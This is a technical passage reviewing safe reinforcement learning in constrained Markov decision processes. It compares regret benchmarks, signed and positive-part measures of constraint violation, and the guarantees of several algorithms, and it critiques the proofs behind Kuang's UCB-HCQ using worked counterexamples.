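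If nothing is random, an agent can stay within its budget by subtracting each cost as it occurs. This fails in a random environment. Suppose a vehicle with an expected-cost budget of 0.5 is equally likely to meet a flood, which costs 1.0 whatever it does, or an open road, where it can drive slowly at no cost or fast at a cost of 0.5. The flood alone adds 0.5 to the expected cost, which uses the whole budget, so the vehicle can meet the limit only if it always drives slowly on the open road. But a vehicle that tracks only the cost it has actually incurred still has 0.5 left on the open road and may drive fast. If it does, its expected cost is 0.75, because in the flood it has no permitted action and incurs the cost of 1.0 anyway.

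Brahmanage and Kumar replace subtraction with the update

$$x' = V_C^*(s') + \frac{x - Q_C^*(s,a)}{\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Each possible next state receives the lowest expected cost from there on, plus whatever the agent had to spare. In the example, with $\gamma = 1$, nothing is spare, so the flood receives 1.0 and the open road 0, which rules out driving fast. They prove that under this rule the agent always has a permitted action and that its expected cost stays within the original budget, provided that some policy can meet that budget.

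They acknowledge that the rule may also exclude valid policies. With a budget of 0.75, the delivery vehicle can detour in every jam, but the update gives it only $0.1 + (0.75 - 0.45) = 0.4$ in a jam, so it has to wait. The rule would not permit a detour until the budget reached 1.05, which is more than the vehicle burns on any trip. Here a rule for an expected-cost limit is stricter than a limit on every run, because it gives each branch the same spare amount. McMahan's method can give more to the jam because the spare amount isn't needed on the clear road.

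In grid worlds small enough to solve exactly, Brahmanage and Kumar found only a small loss of reward compared with the linear program, and the loss shrank as the environment became less random. On a benchmark of 38 tasks, their agents kept the average cost within the limit in every task. The guarantee still applies to the average cost, and single runs can be far from it. In one task, where a simulated robot has to press buttons, the cost was 0.79 ± 2.10 on a scale where 1 is the limit, so some results must have been well above the limit. In a simulation based on ship traffic in the Singapore Strait, their agent came too close to another vessel in 26 per cent of test runs, compared with 30 per cent for the human captains whose voyages it had learned from.

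## Reward regret under a budget: the benchmark and the measure of violation

Under Definition 2, the goal is the lowest reward regret within the budget, but regret depends on which policy's reward is used as the benchmark. In this section, the limit again applies to expected cost, every episode starts in the same state, policies may randomise, and $b = B/K$ is each episode's share of the budget.

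### The best policy overall as benchmark

Kuang compares the learner with $V^*$, the highest expected reward of any policy, whether or not that policy fits the budget. A learner that obeys a binding budget therefore has some regret that learning cannot remove.

Because expected reward and cost are linear in the occupancy measure, no plan within the total budget can earn more than repeating the best valid policy, whose expected reward is $V^*(b)$. If the learner's policies $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_K$ fit the budget, then

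$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} V_1^{\pi_k}(s_1) \le K\,V^*(b), \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad G_r(K) \ge K\,\big(V^* - V^*(b)\big).$$

In the two-policy example, $V^* = 1$ and $V^*(0.5) = 0.65$, so any plan within the budget has regret of at least $0.35K$, or 3.5 over ten episodes. The plan that uses each action five times reaches this bound, since it earns 6.5 and the benchmark earns 10. Its regret is linear even though no plan within the budget could do better. Similarly, the delivery vehicle with a share of 0.6 loses at least 0.1 per trip, because its best valid policy earns 0.8 and taking the detour in every jam earns 0.9.

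Therefore, if the budget binds and the share $b$ stays fixed as $K$ grows, no learner can both stay within budget and have regret of order $\sqrt{K}$ against $V^*$.

### The best valid policy as benchmark

Most later work uses $V^*(b)$ as the benchmark instead. The regret is then

$$\mathrm{Reg}_b(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \Big( V^*(b) - V_1^{\pi_k}(s_1) \Big),$$

and the plan that uses each action five times has a regret of zero. Apart from an average over the learner's randomness, the two kinds of regret differ by a fixed amount:

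$$G_r(K) = K\,\big(V^* - V^*(b)\big) + \mathrm{Reg}_b(K).$$

The fixed amount is the reward that even someone who knew the environment would lose to the constraint. It helps in deciding how large a budget should be. For instance, raising the share from 0.5 to 0.6 in the two-policy example lowers this loss from 0.35 to about 0.23 per episode. $\mathrm{Reg}_b(K)$ measures the reward the learner loses by not knowing the environment. Since the fixed amount is the same for every learner, both benchmarks rank learners in the same order, and Definition 2 has the same solutions with either. But only regret against $V^*(b)$ can show whether a learner within a binding budget is still improving.

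The benchmark could instead be the best deterministic policy that fits the share. That policy earns only 0.3 per episode, so the plan that uses each action five times has a regret of $3 - 6.5 = -3.5$ without overspending. Work on knapsack problems often uses a more demanding benchmark, the best policy that can react to how much of the total budget is left.

If an adversary can change the costs from episode to episode, no learner can guarantee that both its violation and its regret against the best fixed policy that turns out to satisfy the constraints grow more slowly than $K$. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues, 2025), which allows such costs, cites this result from a 2009 paper by Mannor and colleagues. The result holds even with a single state.

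For this case Stradi and colleagues return to the unconstrained optimum but require the learner to match only a fraction of it,

$$\alpha = \frac{\sigma}{1+\sigma},$$

where $\sigma$ is the margin by which the safest policy stays within the limit in its worst state and action. A simple mixture shows why this fraction is achievable. Suppose no step can exceed the limit by more than 1. A learner that follows the safest policy with probability $1/(1+\sigma)$ saves at least $\sigma/(1+\sigma)$ per step on average. If it follows the unconstrained optimum the rest of the time, it overspends by at most the same amount, so the mixture is valid and earns at least the fraction $\alpha$ of the optimum. In the two-policy example, $\sigma$ is 0.3 and $\alpha$ is about 0.23. Even a learner that always uses the cheap action earns more than this, so the guarantee is weak there.

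### Regret below zero

Regret against $V^*(b)$ can be negative, unlike regret against $V^*$. A learner that always uses the high-cost action earns 0.35 more per episode than the best valid policy, so after ten episodes its regret is $-3.5$, but it has spent 8 from a budget of 5. Judged by regret alone, it looks better than any learner that obeys the budget. Efroni and colleagues note that regret can be negative for this reason, and they always report it with a measure of violation.

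The shadow price $\lambda^*$ limits how much reward a learner can gain by overspending. If its total expected cost is $B + v$, it earns no more than it would by repeating the best policy for that larger budget, which is $K\,V^*(b + v/K)$. Since $V^*(b)$ is concave in the budget, this is at most $K\,V^*(b) + \lambda^* v$, and so

$$\mathrm{Reg}_b(K) \ge -\lambda^* v.$$

With $\lambda^* = 7/6$, overspending by 3 can gain at most 3.5, and the learner that always uses the dear action gains exactly that much. By the same inequality, a learner with a regret of only 1,000 against $V^*$ over a million episodes would have to exceed its budget of 500,000 by at least 299,000.

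### Two ways to add up violations

Signed violation lets savings in one episode offset overspending in another, while positive-part violation counts only the overspending:

$$\mathrm{Viol}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big( C_1^{\pi_k}(s_1) - b \big), \qquad \mathrm{Viol}_+(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big[ C_1^{\pi_k}(s_1) - b \big]_+,$$

where $[x]_+ = \max\{x, 0\}$. One can take the positive part of each episode's reward regret in the same way, so that reward gained by overspending does not hide losses elsewhere. The two-policy example gives the following totals over ten episodes, with $V^*(b)$ as the benchmark.

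| Learner | Signed regret | Positive-part regret | Signed violation | Positive-part violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always dear | −3.5 | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Always cheap | 3.5 | 3.5 | −3.0 | 0 |
| Alternates between dear and cheap | 0 | 1.75 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Tosses a fair coin in every episode | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The alternating learner goes 0.3 over its share in five episodes and stays 0.3 below it in the other five. It is perfect by the signed measures, although half of its policies are invalid. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) describes how a learner can likewise have zero regret despite being unsafe in every second episode.

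Müller and colleagues call the signed measures weak and the positive-part measures strong, while Ghosh, Zhou and Shroff (2024), in *Towards Achieving Sub-linear Regret and Hard Constraint Violation in Model-free RL*, call signed violation soft and positive-part violation hard. By Ghosh and colleagues' definition, Kuang's hard-constrained problem limits only soft violation, because a total expected cost of at most $B$ is the same as a signed violation of at most zero.

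Positive-part violation, unlike signed violation, limits how many episodes can exceed their share of the budget by a given amount. Each episode that exceeds its share by at least $\varepsilon$ adds at least $\varepsilon$ to the sum, so there can be at most $\mathrm{Viol}_+(K)/\varepsilon$ such episodes. If the sum grows more slowly than $K$, the fraction of such episodes tends to zero.

### When savings can make up for overspending

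If all episodes draw on one stock of fuel, the signed measure is the right one. The alternating learner uses exactly the 5 units available, and it doesn't matter which trips used them, so the positive-part measure would penalise it for a violation of 1.5 that does no harm. However, the signed violation must then be at most zero at the end. A bound that grows like $\sqrt{K}$ makes the shortfall per trip negligible in the long run, but the vehicle can still run out of fuel because the bound allows total use to exceed the stock.

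The order of the episodes can also matter. Suppose the vehicle receives 0.5 units before each trip and can store what it does not use. If it starts with the action that uses 0.2 units, it has 0.3 left, and the next 0.5 brings it to the 0.8 that the other action needs. If it starts with the 0.8-unit action, it runs out on the first trip. In such cases, the signed violation has to stay at or below zero after every episode.

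Staying under budget in one episode does not undo harm caused by exceeding it in another. Müller and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that crashes into a wall. Driving very carefully in the next episode does not undo the crash. Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, mention power grids, where violations cause mechanical or thermal stress, and automated anaesthesia, where a few severe violations may do irreversible harm.

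Positive-part violation is only partly suited to these cases. It adds up the sizes of the breaches, so a hundred excesses of 0.01 count as much as one excess of 1, although an anaesthetist would be unlikely to treat them as equal. It also depends on expected costs. The learner that tosses a coin and the learner that alternates both use the high-cost action in about half of their episodes, but the coin-tossing learner has zero positive-part violation because each of its policies has an expected cost of 0.5. If a cost of 0.8 in one episode injures someone, both learners injure people equally often, and only a limit on realised cost would rule out these injuries.

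### Bounds from linear programming and from prices

Efroni and colleagues analysed four algorithms in 2020. All four keep regret and violation to order $\sqrt{K}$, but only two do so for the positive-part measures, a difference that shaped much of the later work.

The two algorithms with the stronger guarantee, OptCMDP and OptCMDP-bonus, solve a linear program before each episode. They use optimistic estimates, so the best valid policy remains available with high probability. The policy $\pi_k$ that the program selects has an optimistic cost $\underline{C}^{\pi_k}$ of at most $b$. Its true cost therefore satisfies

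$$C_1^{\pi_k}(s_1) - b \;\le\; C_1^{\pi_k}(s_1) - \underline{C}^{\pi_k}.$$

The right-hand side is the error in the cost estimate. It is at least zero, so it also bounds the positive part of the left-hand side, and the errors add up to order $\sqrt{K}$, as the bonuses do in an unconstrained problem. The same argument works for reward. The argument applies to each episode separately, so the proof does not use episodes under budget to offset episodes over budget.

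OptCMDP also searches over all transition probabilities that fit the data, so its program has about $S^2AH$ unknowns. OptCMDP-bonus uses the estimated probabilities with a larger bonus and needs only $SAH$ unknowns, but its bound has an extra term of at least $S^3AH^4$. With 10 states, 2 actions and 5 steps, this term is 1.25 million before constants. Each episode adds at most 5 to the regret, so the bound is uninformative for the first 250,000 episodes.

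The other two algorithms, OptDual-CMDP and OptPrimalDual-CMDP, avoid linear programs by penalising cost with a weight that they adjust after each episode. They are easier to use in large problems because they need only an ordinary backward recursion. However, their analysis assumes that a strictly valid policy exists, and it bounds only the signed measures. Efroni and colleagues believe that this weakness comes from the method, not the proof.

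The two-policy example supports this view. Once the penalty weight is near $7/6$, a learner that reacts to it alternates between the two actions, so its positive-part violation grows by 0.15 per episode on average while its signed violation hardly changes. According to Müller and colleagues, such oscillations also occur in practice. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) compares a new method with another whose penalty weight varied about three times as widely in simulations of quadrotor and building control. The other method's policy exceeded the budget about four times as often on the quadrotor and nine times as often in the building. Upward swings in the weight made the policy too cautious, which reduced its reward, and downward swings led to violations.

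### Zero violation in total

If only the total matters, a learner can aim slightly below its budget and use the savings to pay for its early mistakes. Wei, Liu and Ying (2021), in *A Provably-Efficient Model-Free Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, do this with Triple-Q. The algorithm is model-free, which means that it updates its estimates of reward and cost directly from experience and does not estimate transition probabilities. In terms of costs, it works as follows:

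1. At each step, the learner takes the action with the highest estimated reward minus a price times the estimated cost.
2. The price is proportional to a running total $Z$, called a virtual queue, which the learner updates once every $K^{0.6}$ episodes.
3. $Z$ rises if the estimated cost over those episodes averaged more than the budget minus a small margin, and otherwise falls, though never below zero.

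The margin is of order $K^{-0.2}$, so over $K$ episodes it adds up to savings of order $K^{0.8}$. For large enough $K$, these savings exceed any overspending by the learner, so the signed violation is at most zero. The drawback is a regret bound of order $K^{0.8}$. The bound assumes that a strictly valid policy exists, but the learner does not need to know one.

With the constants that Wei and colleagues give, "large enough" means at least about $10^{40}$ episodes in the two-policy example. The theorem shows that zero total violation is possible without a model, but it gives no assurance for a run of realistic length. It also does not limit the overspending in any one episode.

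Liu and colleagues use a similar margin in their OptPess-PrimalDual algorithm. The margin shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt{k}$, so the margins add up to order $\sqrt{K}$ and cancel the largest error terms. The remaining signed violation is bounded by a constant.

### Bounds that do not allow cancellation

Ghosh and colleagues showed that a learner can limit positive-part violation without a model or linear programs. Their learner searches for the right Lagrange multiplier before each episode, instead of adjusting it once after each episode. The search starts at zero and raises the multiplier in small steps until the estimated cost of the resulting policy fits the budget or the multiplier reaches $\sqrt{K}$.

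This only works if the policy changes gradually with the price. A learner that always takes the best action would switch from dear to cheap as soon as the price passed $7/6$, without ever mixing them. Ghosh and colleagues therefore use a soft-max policy, which gives better actions a higher probability but leaves some for the others. In the two-policy example, at a price $Y$, the probability of the dear action is

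$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\kappa(0.7 - 0.6Y)}},$$

where $\kappa$ sets how strongly the policy prefers the better action. The probability falls smoothly as the price rises and equals one half at $Y = 7/6$, which is the best valid policy.

The theorem bounds both regret and positive-part violation by order $\sqrt{d^3H^4K}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $d$ is the number of features that describe a state and action. The number of states can be infinite. The theorem does not assume that a strictly valid policy exists. Without that assumption, violation of order $\sqrt{K}$ is unavoidable in the worst case. For example, if the constraint requires the expected reward to reach its maximum, only optimal policies are valid. Violation then equals regret, so the lower bound for unconstrained learning applies to both.

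The drawback is computing time, because the theorem requires a step size for the weight on the constraint that shrinks exponentially with the episode length $H$. For the 300,000 episodes of ten steps that Ghosh and colleagues simulated, the step size would be smaller than $10^{-80}$. They used a far larger one, and their learner found a valid policy after about 150,000 episodes. The violation of two comparison algorithms, including OptPess-PrimalDual, kept growing. Those algorithms earned slightly more reward, as expected from policies that exceed the budget. The results are encouraging, but the theorem does not cover the version they tested.

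Müller and colleagues gave the first efficient primal-dual algorithm whose positive-part regret and violation both grow more slowly than $K$. They add a small bonus for policies that spread their choices across actions and a small penalty on large Lagrange multipliers. When the multiplier is $7/6$, both actions have the same penalised reward, so the bonus makes the equal mixture better than either action alone, and the learner can settle on it instead of alternating. The bonus and penalty also shift the solution slightly away from the true optimum, so the learner has to keep them small, which slows learning. Zuo and colleagues give the resulting rate as $K^{0.93}$.

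Faster rates are possible when there is enough compute to solve linear programs or similar problems. Stradi and colleagues choose each policy from an optimistic estimate of the valid set, much as OptCMDP does. When the costs come from a fixed distribution, their method achieves regret and positive-part violation of order $\sqrt{K}$ without assuming that a strictly valid policy exists, even if an adversary chooses the rewards.

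### A shrinking safety margin

Zuo and colleagues combine the approach of Müller and colleagues with a safety margin. Their algorithm, FlexDOME, tightens the budget for episode $k$ by a margin $\varepsilon_k$ of order $k^{-1/6}$. In simplified form, with $e_k$ for the combined error from estimation and from the gradual price adjustments, they show that

$$\big[C_1^{\pi_k}(s_1) - b\big]_+ \le [e_k - \varepsilon_k]_+, \qquad \big[V^*(b) - V_1^{\pi_k}(s_1)\big]_+ \lesssim e_k + \frac{H}{\Delta}\,\varepsilon_k,$$

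where $\Delta$ is the safety gap. For signed violation, it is enough that the margins add up to as much as the errors do. Here the margin has to cover the error in each episode, apart from a limited number of early ones, because later savings no longer count. Zuo and colleagues choose it to shrink no faster than the error, so the total positive-part violation stays constant up to logarithmic factors. The margins themselves add up to order $K^{5/6}$, which is also the order of the regret.

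The table compares these guarantees, ignoring logarithmic factors. The last column shows the factor by which the number of episodes must grow to cut the average regret bound to a tenth.

| Work | Reward regret | Violation | Assumes a strictly valid policy? | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efroni and colleagues, linear programs | Positive-part, $K^{1/2}$ | Positive-part, $K^{1/2}$ | No | 100 |
| Efroni and colleagues, prices | Signed, $K^{1/2}$ | Signed, $K^{1/2}$ | Yes | 100 |
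| Wei and colleagues | Signed, $K^{0.8}$ | Signed, at most zero for very large $K$ | Yes | 100,000 |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Signed, $K^{1/2}$ | Positive-part, $K^{1/2}$ | No | 100 |
| Müller and colleagues | Positive-part, $K^{0.93}$ | Positive-part, $K^{0.93}$ | Yes | About $2 \times 10^{14}$ |
| Stradi and colleagues, fixed cost distribution | Signed, $K^{1/2}$ | Positive-part, $K^{1/2}$ | No | 100 |
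| Zuo and colleagues | Positive-part, $K^{5/6}$ | Positive-part, nearly constant | Yes | 1,000,000 |

The learner in FlexDOME does not need to know a strictly valid policy, but it must know the safety gap $\Delta$ or a lower bound on it, because it caps the Lagrange multiplier at $4H/\Delta$. The constant can also be large, because the two inequalities hold only once the margin has fallen below half the gap, and before that each episode may exceed its share by as much as $H$. The margin shrinks so slowly that halving the gap makes this initial phase about 64 times as long.

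Zuo and colleagues tested FlexDOME on randomly generated problems with 20 states, 5 actions and 5 steps, averaging the results over five runs. Its violation in each episode stayed near zero, while the two comparison algorithms oscillated and kept accumulating violations. With a fixed limit, FlexDOME had slightly more regret than the better of the two. However, the experiments used a margin 100,000 times smaller than the theorem's, because the theoretical margin was too conservative. The method can therefore work with almost no margin on problems of this kind, but the experiments do not test the guarantee. When Zuo and colleagues removed the entropy bonus and the penalty on large Lagrange multipliers, the severe oscillations returned.

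## Kuang's algorithm UCB-HCQ and what its regret bound shows

Kuang's algorithm for the hard-constrained problem, UCB-HCQ, adapts the optimistic Q-learning of Jin and colleagues, a method for unconstrained problems. Before each choice, it removes the actions whose cost seems too high. It does not subtract a cost penalty from the reward or solve a linear program.

### Q-learning without a budget

Q-learning keeps a table with an estimate $Q_h(s,a)$ for every step, state and action. In the version of Jin and colleagues, every entry starts at $H$, the highest possible reward in an episode. The learner takes the action with the highest entry, observes the reward and the next state $s'$, and updates the entry:

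$$Q_h(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha_t)\,Q_h(s,a) + \alpha_t\big[r_h(s,a) + V_{h+1}(s') + b_t\big].$$

Here $t$ is the number of times the learner has taken this action in this state at this step, and $V_{h+1}(s')$ is the highest entry for the next state, capped at $H$. The bonus $b_t$ shrinks like $\sqrt{H^3/t}$. The learner never estimates transition probabilities. With 10 states, 2 actions and 5 steps, its table has 100 entries, whereas a model of the environment would need 1,000 probabilities.

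The learning rate is $\alpha_t = (H+1)/(H+t)$. A rate of $1/t$ would make each entry a plain average, giving early values of $V_{h+1}$, which are still close to $H$, as much weight as recent ones. Jin and colleagues consider the larger rate essential to avoid regret that is exponential in $H$. In their proof, each step back through the episode multiplies the accumulated error by at most $1 + 1/H$, so $H$ steps multiply it by less than $e \approx 2.7$. The resulting regret is of order $\sqrt{H^4SAT}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. A bonus based on the observed variance lowers this to $\sqrt{H^3SAT}$ in long runs, which is within a factor of $\sqrt{H}$ of the lower bound for any algorithm.

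### UCB-HCQ line by line

UCB-HCQ adds a second table, $P_h(s,a)$, for expected cost. It also takes a fraction $\gamma$ of the budget as an input, and the regret theorem requires $\gamma \le 1/K$. The threshold $\gamma B$ is therefore at most the per-episode share. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Set every $Q_h(s,a)$ to $H$, every $P_h(s,a)$ to 0 and the observed total cost $\hat C$ to 0.
2. At each step, form the affordable set $A_h = \{a : P_h(s_h,a) \le \gamma B\}$.
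3. Take the action in $A_h$ with the highest $Q_h$.
4. Observe the reward and the cost, and add the cost to $\hat C$.
5. If $\hat C$ exceeds $B$, end the whole learning process.
6. Otherwise, move to the next state $s'$ and update both entries for the action just taken:

$$Q_h \leftarrow (1-\alpha_t)Q_h + \alpha_t\big[r_h + V_{h+1}(s') + U_t\big], \qquad P_h \leftarrow (1-\alpha_t)P_h + \alpha_t\big[c_h + C_{h+1}(s') - U'_t\big].$$

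7. Set $V_h(s_h)$ to the highest $Q_h$ in the affordable set, capped at $H$, and $C_h(s_h)$ to the lowest $P_h$ in that set, but never below zero.

With $L = \ln(2SAT/\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the permitted probability of failure, the learning rate and bonuses are

$$\alpha_t = \frac{2H}{2H-1+t}, \qquad U_t = 2\sqrt{\frac{H^3L}{t}}, \qquad U'_t = 2\gamma B\sqrt{\frac{HL}{t}}.$$

This learning rate has the form $1/(1-\beta+\beta t)$, as does the rate of Jin and colleagues, which uses $\beta = 1/(H+1)$. Kuang uses $\beta = 1/(2H)$, which gives older data less weight. With five steps per episode, once the number of visits has doubled, the older half of the data has a weight of about 0.1 per cent, compared with 1.6 per cent under Jin and colleagues' rate and 50 per cent in a plain average.

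Because the bonus lowers the cost estimates, every action is allowed at first. The learner removes an action only when the bonus has shrunk enough for the action's cost estimate to rise above $\gamma B$. The removal is permanent for that state and step, because the estimate there changes only when the learner takes the action. Kuang does not specify what happens if no allowed action is left.

The stopping rule guarantees that, in any environment, the observed total exceeds $B$ by no more than the cost of one step. A learner that stopped as soon as less than one unit of the budget remained would never exceed $B$.

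### A run on the two-policy example

Ten episodes are too few for UCB-HCQ to learn anything, so this version of the two-policy example uses $K = 1{,}000$, $B = 500$, $\gamma = 1/K$ and $\delta = 0.05$, and assumes that every observed reward and cost equals its mean. The threshold is 0.5. After the learner first takes the higher-cost action, that action's estimated cost is $0.8 - 3.36 = -2.56$. The estimate rises above 0.5 only after 223 uses, and the learner then takes the lower-cost action in all remaining episodes.

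The learner takes the high-cost action 223 times and the low-cost one 777 times, earning a reward of 456 and using 334 of the budget. The best valid plan earns 650 and uses the whole budget of 500. The learner exceeds its per-episode share of the budget in 223 episodes and later leaves 0.3 unused in every episode. A longer run does not help. With a million episodes and the same share, the learner excludes the high-cost action after about 360 uses, so its average reward is close to 0.3, although a valid plan could earn 0.65.

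### The two theorems

Kuang's algorithm for the soft-constrained problem, UCB-SCQ, is closer to ordinary Q-learning. It keeps one table for the penalised reward $r_h - \lambda c_h$ and lets the learner take any action. Its bonus is twice the bonus for $Q$ in UCB-HCQ, because penalised rewards can sum to anything between $-H$ and $H$.

Theorem 1 concerns optimism. It states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the learner's estimates $Q_h^k$ and $P_h^k$ at the start of every episode $k$ satisfy

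$$Q_h^k(s,a) \ge Q_h^*(s,a) \qquad\text{and}\qquad P_h^k(s,a) \le P_h^*(s,a).$$

$Q^*$ is based on the most rewarding continuation when there is no budget, and $P^*$ is based on the lowest-cost continuation. The theorem also bounds how far the estimates can be from these values.

Theorem 2 bounds regret. For UCB-SCQ, the bound is of order $\sqrt{H^4SAT\ln(SAT/\delta)}$, the same as for unconstrained Q-learning. For UCB-HCQ, it is

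$$O\Big(H^2SA + \sqrt{H^4SA\,T_a\ln(SAT/\delta)} + (T - T_a)(H + \varepsilon)\Big).$$

The theorem assumes that the expected time until learning becomes stable is at most $T_a$, and that $T_a$ is no greater than $T$. Kuang calls learning stable when, at some step, the affordable set is the same as in the previous episode and no cost estimate in it has changed by more than $\varepsilon$. If the learner may run out of budget before learning becomes stable, the time to stability can be infinite, which violates the assumption.

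The proof has four steps:

1. Split the regret at the episode $k_a$ in which learning becomes stable. Before $k_a$, replace $V^*$ with the learner's own estimate $V^k$, which Theorem 1 is supposed to place at or above $V^*$.
2. Bound the gap between $V^k$ and the true value of the learner's policy at step $h$ by the same gap at step $h+1$, plus the bonus and a random error with mean zero.
3. Repeat this over all $H$ steps. Each step back multiplies the gap by at most $1 + 1/(2H-1)$, or by 2 at most over the whole episode. Adding up the bonuses gives the square-root term, and the initial values of the table give $H^2SA$.
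4. From $k_a$ on, assume that each episode loses as much reward as episode $k_a$ did, plus $\varepsilon$.

Steps 2 and 3 adapt the proof of Jin and colleagues. The last step produces the linear term.

### A bound that is informative only until stability

No step can lose more than 1 in reward, so the regret after stability is at most $T - T_a$. The last term of the bound is at least $H$ times as large. The extra factor comes from the appendix, where Kuang writes the loss of one episode as a sum of differences in $Q$ over all steps. The first difference alone equals the loss of the episode. Each $Q_h$ includes all later rewards, so summing the differences counts those rewards repeatedly.

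The bound therefore gets worse the sooner the learner settles. The table shows the bound for a million episodes with 10 states, 2 actions and 5 steps, leaving out constants, logarithms, $\varepsilon$ and the small first term. The largest possible regret in this problem is 5 million.

| Share of the run before stability | Square-root term | Linear term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 250,000 | 0 | 250,000 |
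| 99% | 249,000 | 250,000 | 499,000 |
| 90% | 237,000 | 2,500,000 | 2,737,000 |
| 50% | 177,000 | 12,500,000 | 12,677,000 |

Correcting the factor of $H$ would not remove the linear growth. Part of that growth is unavoidable because Kuang's benchmark does not account for the budget. In the two-policy example, the unavoidable loss is 0.35 per episode, but UCB-HCQ eventually loses 0.7, and the last term of the bound allows at least 1. The bound does not separate the loss caused by the budget from the additional loss caused by the algorithm.

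The definition of stability is also too weak for the fourth step of the proof. In the run above, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, learning counts as stable at the start of episode 9 because the cost estimates are changing slowly by then. The learner excludes the high-cost action more than 200 episodes later, and from then on loses 0.7 per episode instead of nothing. The parameter $\varepsilon$ limits changes in estimated cost, but even a tiny change can push an action over the threshold and cause a large loss of reward. The theorem holds despite these errors only because its last term exceeds any possible loss.

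Kuang concludes from the two bounds that hard constraints guarantee safety but increase regret. The bounds do not establish this, because an upper bound does not show how much regret an algorithm actually incurs, and because the two bounds measure different things. In the delivery example with $\lambda = 1$, UCB-SCQ should learn to wait in every jam, which loses 0.2 per trip against $V^*$. Its square-root bound can therefore apply only to the shortfall in penalised reward.

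The conclusion itself is right, because a binding budget reduces the achievable reward even when the learner knows the environment. Kuang also usefully defines the hard and soft problems side by side and gives each an algorithm built on the same method, so readers can see what the budget changes.

### Why the optimism claim fails for reward

The square-root term relies on Theorem 1, whose proof has a gap. Appendix D.2 proves optimism for the penalised rewards in UCB-SCQ and for the costs in UCB-HCQ, but Kuang omits the proof for $Q$ in UCB-HCQ, saying that it follows the same procedure.

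The argument works backwards from the last step. If all estimates at step $h+1$ are optimistic, extending this to step $h$ requires the estimated value of the next state to be at least its true optimal value. This holds in UCB-SCQ because the learner takes the maximum over all actions. The argument also works for costs in UCB-HCQ, because the excluded actions have the highest estimated costs, so removing them does not change the minimum. But an excluded action may also have the highest reward, and then the maximum over the remaining actions can be lower than $V^*$. Kuang's Lemma E.1 obscures this problem by restricting both maxima to affordable actions, although $V^*$ is a maximum over all actions.

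Suppose the first step of each episode involves no choice, reward or cost. It leads to a common state in 999 episodes out of 1,000 and to a rare state in the other. Both states offer the two actions of the two-policy example, the share is 0.5, and there are a million episodes. If every observed cost equals its mean and $\delta = 0.05$, the learner excludes the higher-cost action in a state after using it there about 580 times. In the common state, this happens within about the first thousand episodes. The estimate $Q_1$ then falls towards 0.3, while $Q_1^*$ is 1.0, so the estimate is no longer optimistic.

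The learner does not exclude the costly action in the rare state until it has played about 580,000 episodes. The fourth step of the proof needs stability to mean that no affordable set will change again, and in that sense learning is not stable before then. In the meantime, the learner loses about 0.7 in almost every episode. If the rare state were rarer, the total loss over this period would grow in proportion to $T_a$, whereas the theorem allows it to grow only like $\sqrt{T_a}$. Under Kuang's weaker definition, stability usually comes early, and the linear term covers most of the run. The theorem does not show that learning is efficient under either definition.

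The restricted maximum is nevertheless a sensible choice for the algorithm. *Deep Constrained Q-learning* (Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues, 2020) uses the same restriction and illustrates what happens without it. In the example, one route leads to a junction with an unsafe branch worth 3 and a safe branch worth 1, and another route leads safely to a reward of 2. A learner that ignores safety until it acts takes the first route because of the branch worth 3, but then has to take the safe branch and receives only 1, whereas a learner that leaves unsafe actions out of its updates takes the second route. UCB-HCQ similarly learns what a state is worth under the actions it classes as within the cost budget. This value is useful for choosing actions, but it is not an upper bound on $V^*$.

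Optimism does hold for a different benchmark. Let $V^{\gamma}$ be the highest value attainable with actions whose true minimum cost $P^*$ is at most $\gamma B$. As long as the cost estimates are optimistic, all these actions remain in the set the learner chooses from, so its value estimates stay at or above $V^{\gamma}$. However, $V^{\gamma}$ can be lower or higher than the reward of the best valid policy. In the two-policy example, it is 0.3, while the best valid policy earns 0.65. In the two-step case below, it is higher than any policy can earn within the budget.

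The cost estimates are not always optimistic either. The proof treats each observed cost as if it equalled its mean, so the bonus $U'_t$ covers only the randomness of the next state. Suppose episodes have one step and two actions, with $K = 1{,}000$ and $B = 100$, and one action costs 1 with probability 8 per cent and 0 otherwise. Its expected cost of 0.08 is within the per-episode budget of $B/K = 0.1$. If the first use costs 1, subtracting the bonus of 0.67 gives an estimate of 0.33, which is above 0.1, so the learner permanently excludes a valid action. The 8 per cent chance of this already exceeds the 5 per cent failure rate that the theorem permits. A larger bonus would solve the problem, but the learner would also take longer to exclude actions that exceed the budget.

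### A two-step case in which the whole budget buys nothing

The affordability test can fail even when all estimates are exact. The following case is not in Kuang's thesis but follows from the rules of UCB-HCQ. Each episode has two steps, with the same two actions available at each step.

| Action | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 0.5 | 0 |
| Dear | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The budget is $B = 0.5K$, so with $\gamma = 1/K$ the threshold is 0.5. At the second step, the high-cost action costs exactly 0.5 and passes the test. At the first step, its estimated cost is 0.5 plus the cost of the lowest-cost continuation, which is zero, so it also passes. The high-cost action earns more reward, so after some early exploration the learner takes it at both steps.

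Each episode then costs 1, twice its share of the budget. The learner uses up the budget after about $K/2$ episodes, exceeds it by 0.5 at the next step, and stops. It has earned 2 per episode, or about $K$ in total. The best valid plan takes the costly action once per episode and earns $1.5K$. Always taking the zero-cost action would also earn $K$, without using any of the budget.

Two features of the test cause the failure. The estimate $P$ assumes that the learner will take the lowest-cost actions for the rest of the episode, but the learner chooses actions by reward. The threshold also stays at $\gamma B$ at every step, however much cost the learner has already incurred. Lowering $\gamma$ does not help, because the higher-cost action has the same estimated cost at both steps. Any threshold below 0.5 therefore eventually rules it out at both, and the learner again earns only about $K$ over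 a long run.

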